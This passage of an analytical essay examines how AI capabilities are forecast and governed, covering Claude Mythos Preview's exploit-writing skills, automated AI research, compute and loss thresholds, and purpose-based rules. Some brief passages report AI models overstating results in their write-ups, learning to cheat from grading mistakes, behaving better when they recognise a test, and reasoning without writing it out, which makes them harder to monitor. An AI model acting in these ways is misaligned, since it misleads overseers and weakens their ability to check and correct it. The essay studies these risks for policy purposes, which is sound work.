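Small choices also changed the results. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must measure their losses on a shared text. When that text came from a dataset called C4, models trained on another dataset, RedPajama, seemed to improve faster on a conversational question-answering test than models trained on C4. When the shared text was computer code, the order reversed. A test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, partly because the studies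 offered different numbers of answer choices.

Some of the failures may have simple causes. Scores on one reading test showed no trend in a study whose models had very similar losses, but showed one in a study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and expect better methods to make forecasts more reliable, so their figure of 39% is a fair warning about current practice but doesn't establish a permanent limit.

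### What a single number can predict

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so much of the variation in scores comes from a common factor. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues use this to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Their approach comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. In its standard form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

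$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. When *a* is 1, a model three points below the difficulty scores about 5%, and one three points above scores about 95%. As capability grows steadily, scores on each benchmark therefore rise slowly, then rapidly, and then level off. The researchers can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks link them.

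The research group Epoch AI publishes an index built this way, and Anthropic has its own version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an index based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic used it to check whether its models had begun to improve faster. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the trend. This wide range shows that the measure is rough. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model's score precisely, and Anthropic says a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have made the model's strengths look larger or smaller.

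An index like this gives a good first guess about a specific skill when a benchmark for that skill already exists and the model's strengths resemble those of earlier models. It can't predict when models will gain a skill that nobody has tested, because the skill's difficulty is unknown. It also misses skills at which a model is unusually strong or weak for its overall score. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the hardest FrontierMath problems than on AutomationBench, and a single capability score can fit both results only by treating AutomationBench's professional tasks as harder than those math problems. They may be harder for current models, but the index wouldn't explain why.

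### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at breaking into software for general release. It instead gave a limited group of companies and organizations access for defensive work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

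The largest change was in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which they call a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the defensive program, also attributes the capabilities to strong coding and reasoning.

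This account is plausible because understanding why a program fails helps with both repairing and attacking it. It also fits the timing, since Anthropic's general index and the security results rose together. But it is the company's own description, and it includes little about the data. According to the system card, Anthropic trained the model on public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public web contains a lot of writing about security flaws, so the model may have had unintended practice, as GPT-2 did with translation. Researchers could test the claim by using O'Brien and colleagues' filtering method to train a copy without material on software flaws, then comparing it with the finished model.

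If Anthropic's account is right, the skills were unspecified, in that no part of training targeted them. They were only partly unintended, because Anthropic wanted a model that was very good at code, and finding and fixing flaws is an ordinary part of programming. Anthropic was also measuring offensive skills before Mythos Preview, on a scale from simple crashes to complete control of a program. This testing means the company thought the skills might appear, though not that it was trying to create them.

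The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had been tracking the same skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person 20 hours by AISI's estimate.

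The simulation shows how an all-or-nothing score can exaggerate a change. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, a substantial but unremarkable improvement over the 16 completed by Opus 4.6, the next-best model. Measured by finished attacks, the result rose from zero to 3 out of 10. However, partial credit doesn't remove every jump. On Anthropic's scale of crash severity, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five levels once in about 7,000 runs and never got higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top level on ten separate programs.

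AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in expert working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 8 months by AISI's November 2025 estimate and every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate. Over a year, the first rate would make tasks 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times, so three months of new results had roughly doubled the one-year forecast. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

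AISI can't tell precisely by how much. Its set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so the tasks were too easy to show the model's limit. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The network simulations also had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than well-protected systems.

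Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also estimates the size of the surprise, using an index that combines about fifteen security benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Extrapolating the trend, even on a specialized index, would therefore have predicted these improvements later than they happened.

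Most of those benchmarks measure how well models write exploits. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organizations rose sharply after its release, but so did spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. "Cybersecurity" is too broad a category for one forecast, since models had apparently become good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them.

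Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, and for the first time Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use began on February 24. But the system card describes the leap in security skills as something Anthropic saw in testing. The company could use general measures to predict a stronger model, but it had to test particular skills to learn which had changed most.

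GPT-5.5, which came from a different company, reached a similar level on several of the same tests. This makes it less likely that the skills came from some peculiarity of Anthropic's training, although both companies train heavily on code. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI wrote that *if* offensive skill is a byproduct of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, more could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* presents the byproduct account as AISI's view of a broader trend. The conditional version is better because AISI's tests measure what a model can do and can't show which part of training produced that ability.

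### Protein design by general-purpose models

Protein design raises similar questions. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five intended targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report by the journal *Nature*.

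Specialized models helped supply the protein sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% is the combined system's result. To learn how much the general model contributed, researchers would need to compare it with the specialized tools working alone on the same targets. The ability may also have been intended, even though next-token prediction doesn't specify protein design. In September, OpenAI was already publishing GPT-6 Astra's score on GeneBench Pro, a biology benchmark.

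That score would have been a poor guide to whether the next version could design a useful protein. Even an 11% success rate may be quite useful in a laboratory that can test designs and discard the failures. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, 20 designs give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The score at which an ability starts to matter depends on how easily someone can check the results, which neither the loss nor a general index measures.

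## What safety work should watch: stated goals, training inputs or measured abilities

Particular abilities are hard to forecast, so people who want to prevent harm from AI have to choose what to watch. They can follow what laboratories say they are trying to build, what goes into training, or what finished models can do. The byproduct account seems to count against watching aims:

1. To prevent harm, people need to know what a model can do, ideally before it is in wide use.
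2. Training gives models some abilities that their developers didn't seek, such as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits.
3. A list of the developers' aims leaves these abilities out.
4. Anyone who relies on stated aims will therefore miss some of the abilities that matter.

This is a good argument against judging an existing model by its developer's aims. Aims can also mislead in the other direction, because a laboratory may announce something and not build it. In 2016 OpenAI set out to build a robot that does housework, but ten years later its main product is a language model.

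Stated goals can still be useful, because the argument shows only that some abilities appear without anyone aiming for them. Someone who took OpenAI's broadest goal seriously in 2017 would have been better prepared for GPT-3 than someone who had studied its plans for self-play.

### How aims turn into abilities

A laboratory can now train a model directly for a particular skill by writing practice tasks, building graders and setting aside computing power. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Developers have to choose which environments to build, so their aims should reveal more about a model from 2026 than about GPT-2, whose developers could choose little besides the web pages in its training data.

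Companies also commit money to large goals years ahead. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* covers both these targets and the company's computing plans. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as preferring to define this goal "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". By the following spring, OpenAI had refocused its entire research operation on the project, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report cited in AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*.

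Anthropic seems to have a similar aim. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's filing for its stock market listing, that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI would develop the next generation of AI. That is one reader's interpretation, but such a filing is a better source on aims than a launch event, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. An amended version listed $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

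### Did OpenAI's research targets predict anything?

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Most of its evidence is about how much researchers use these systems. By mid-August, coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at public prices. The evidence that the agents work independently is weaker. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents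 wrote.

OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and measured the result, so this isn't independent confirmation. The phrase "under human direction" also makes the target easier to reach than some people may have assumed in 2025. Still, the announcement was a fairly good forecast. Someone who trusted it would have correctly expected AI to do a large part of routine research work by the fall of 2026, but might have overestimated how well AI would work alone.

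Outside tests show that AI models still fall well short of humans at inventing training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent one as good as a recent human method they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

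*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks in this area consist of narrow tasks with easily verified results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder test with two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

### How much faster is the research?

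AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

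This rests partly on Anthropic's capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change, and it guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

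Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model's capability depends on the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. On a logarithmic scale the two add up, so capability grows at the rate g_C + g_S, where g_C is the growth rate of computation and g_S that of algorithmic efficiency. If the total doubles while g_C stays the same, the new rate for algorithms is

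$$g_S' = 2(g_C + g_S) - g_C = 2g_S + g_C$$

If computation and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computation, they must now be improving 2.5 times as fast.

Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of their product. Tripling progress with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, she gets a factor of 4 to 9. She then raises this to about 10, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

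The result depends heavily on assuming that researchers' work and computing power are equally important. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, a factor of 2.5 to 3 in algorithmic progress would take only about 4 to 5 times as much work. Even then, the effect on researchers would be much larger than the headline "twice as fast" suggests.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organizational investment. Yet in an interview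 published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

OpenAI's aim was useful for deciding what to measure. People could tell from it that automated research was coming and roughly when, but not how much it would speed up progress. Counts of AI-written code aren't enough to determine that either, since Google DeepMind had plenty of such code and reported no acceleration.

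### Laws that count generality and computation

Lawmakers have mostly avoided relying on developers' stated goals. The European Union's AI Act applies certain duties to "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such breadth is hard to measure, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a rule of thumb. A model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

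The shortcut works well for chatbots but can miss risks from specialized models. The DNA model Evo 2 used more than twenty times that much computation in training, but it doesn't meet the other half of the test because it generates nucleotide sequences. A 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

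The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or number of users. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. This is a significant gap if the most capable models are internal. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration shows up clearly only when its unreleased models are included.

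California's 2025 law SB 53 requires developers of "frontier models" to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A frontier model is one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It must also be "designed for generality of output", so coverage depends partly on what the developer intended. This requirement matters little for chatbots, whose developers advertise their breadth, but a developer could use it to argue that an unexpectedly general system isn't covered.

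Training computation is a convenient trigger for oversight because developers can estimate it before training starts, regulators can check it against records, and nobody has to think of the right test first. But it measures only one input, and it becomes a worse guide to ability every year as algorithms improve.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had pushed the frontier. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had been far higher. In early 2025, Anthropic had already told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model, though future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quoted.

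Kaplan said "most," so his remark is compatible with Anthropic's largest models being over the line, as another commenter points out in a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. If one of them is, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as a company, but the law's duties for each new frontier model don't apply to the smaller models.

Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, according to 机器之心. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, this tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover more companies whose models are well behind the leaders'.

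Kaplan thinks computing power still matters. Laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating data, even if no single training run is especially large. A company's total computing power may therefore be a better warning sign than the size of its largest training run.

### Could regulators use the training loss instead?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another trigger in November 2026. Laboratories would agree on limits for pretraining loss and promise not to pass each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects better algorithms. It also summarizes a wide range of abilities, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

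These are real advantages if abilities arrive as byproducts of prediction, and the match Du and colleagues found between loss and test scores supports the idea to some extent. But their models were all trained on the same data, and developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning. The main objection in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gains from that later stage. Those gains can be large, as OpenAI's models show.

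| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability across three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140.5 while their losses stayed almost identical. Kaplan thinks a low loss means a model is at least fairly capable, but that reinforcement learning may have made a model with a high loss more capable than its loss suggests.

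A developer could also easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it adjusts the training step size near the end of pretraining. Customers wouldn't notice, because they never use the raw pretrained model. To lower a finished product's score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

Kaplan also worries that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, they might put smaller models through more intense reinforcement learning, where grading mistakes can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic ran the same automated alignment audit on four related models, and the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most signs of recognizing tests, and a model may behave better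 only because it recognizes a test.

Pachocki's proposal addresses a danger that Kaplan's figures leave out. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI found this, but thinks the models that do the monitoring will also improve. He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

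### Thresholds for particular abilities

In their safety frameworks, leading laboratories name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each, and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. These thresholds don't depend on why a model has an ability, so they work equally well for abilities nobody sought, provided someone tests for them.

GPT-6 Astra is a fairly encouraging example. On August 7, 2026, almost four weeks before its release, preliminary evidence suggested that it might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI then required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work that the company analyzed, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. The rule protected one risky model without slowing reinforcement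 learning much overall, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI development.

A threshold for automated research is harder to set because it requires measuring speed. Anthropic's framework has one for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's research work plausibly explains the speedup.

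In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version of the same risk report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speedup did exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The measure is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold.

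METR had found an earlier report, from February, even less convincing. It relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how much faster AI makes them.

Anthropic wrote at the start of November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Cotra had already argued that the observed evidence alone showed the threshold had been crossed. Including expectations was sensible, since a warning that comes only after the event is of little use, but it leaves a great deal to the company's judgment.

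More detailed measures might make it easier to see which part of AI research is changing. Epoch AI has divided the research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish AI's share of their research, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Outsiders would still have to verify these figures.

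Ability thresholds also miss dangers that nobody thought to list, and tests can become too easy to show a model's limits, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests did with Mythos Preview. The thresholds measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, so emergent misalignment could make a model much more dangerous without changing its score on any skill.

### Rules that depend on purpose

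Some people want to restrict what developers may try to build. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, were among those who signed. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks, and says building it is the "stated goal" of many leading companies.

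The proposed ban defines superintelligence by ability, but it would have to work before any system has that ability. Until then, regulators could recognize a forbidden project only by its purpose or its inputs. If broad ability is mostly a byproduct of narrow training, a company might build superintelligence while trying to make an AI that programs better. It could also continue the same research under a different name.

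Supporters of watching stated goals can reasonably answer that the leading companies have been building general systems deliberately, and that they raised money and hired researchers by promising such systems. A company that couldn't promise investors superintelligence would find it harder to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, whatever it privately hoped to build. This argument weakens as algorithms improve, because a smaller and quieter project can then do more.

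The condition of scientific consensus is also a problem because researchers would have to agree on the safety of a system that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker systems, but this only works if behavior carries over to stronger ones. The surprises in earlier generations of models are a reason to doubt that it does. Supporters of the ban could reply that this doubt is why the ban should stay until the theory is better.

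Other proposals would permit narrow AI, or "tool AI" that people direct, while restricting general systems that act on their own. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and wants stricter rules for systems that have more of the three. One advantage is that this leaves most useful AI alone, such as protein models and chess engines, which may be superhuman at their tasks but can't run a company.

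Michaud and colleagues' work on narrow AI suggests that some hard skills may be learnable only through broad training. If so, a ban on generality would also prevent some narrow abilities. However, their evidence comes from an artificial puzzle, and many strong specialized systems exist. Data filtering is a compromise that can remove dangerous knowledge while keeping a model broadly useful, but the model is still general.

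Tools are also easy to turn into agents. Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would prefer systems that act over systems that only advise, because acting is faster and gives an AI more to learn from. Events have supported this. Developers gave language models access to browsers and code, trained them to use both, and sold the results as agents. A rule about design would therefore need a second rule about what people may connect a model to. The second rule may be easier to enforce, since the owner of a computer system controls access to it.

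Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, try to make it possible to check what AI companies use their computing power for. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with details such as the user, the model and the data. It would then classify the jobs and publish the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

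The proposal depends on separating research that makes models more capable from other research. Computing jobs that answer customers' questions are easy to classify, but training a model to follow instructions is hard to classify because it can make the model both safer and more useful. Companies would also have a strong incentive to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Nobody has shown this in practice. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

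Records like these are still a better basis for a rule than public statements, because a company can quickly change its mission statement but can't easily hide what most of its chips are doing from an auditor with access to the logs.

### Three cases

The best thing to watch depends on the danger. In the table below, Evo 2 represents specialized scientific models. Its developers made misuse harder by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. Counting the operations used in training would not reveal this exclusion.

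| Case | Stated aims | Training inputs | Measured abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned security skills (Mythos Preview) | Weak: they pointed to better coding, not to exploits | Some warning from heavy training on code, but little about timing | Best: tests found the skills before general release, though some were too easy to show the limit |
| Automated AI research (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Good for direction and rough timing, poor for the size of the effect | Useful if they include total computing power and how companies divide it; the size of one training run says little | Necessary but uncertain: agents fail at open-ended research while probably speeding up people's work |
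| A specialized scientific model (Evo 2) | Good for intended uses, poor for misuse | Best early evidence, if regulators look at the data; general computation thresholds miss it | Needs tests made for its field, because general benchmarks don't apply |
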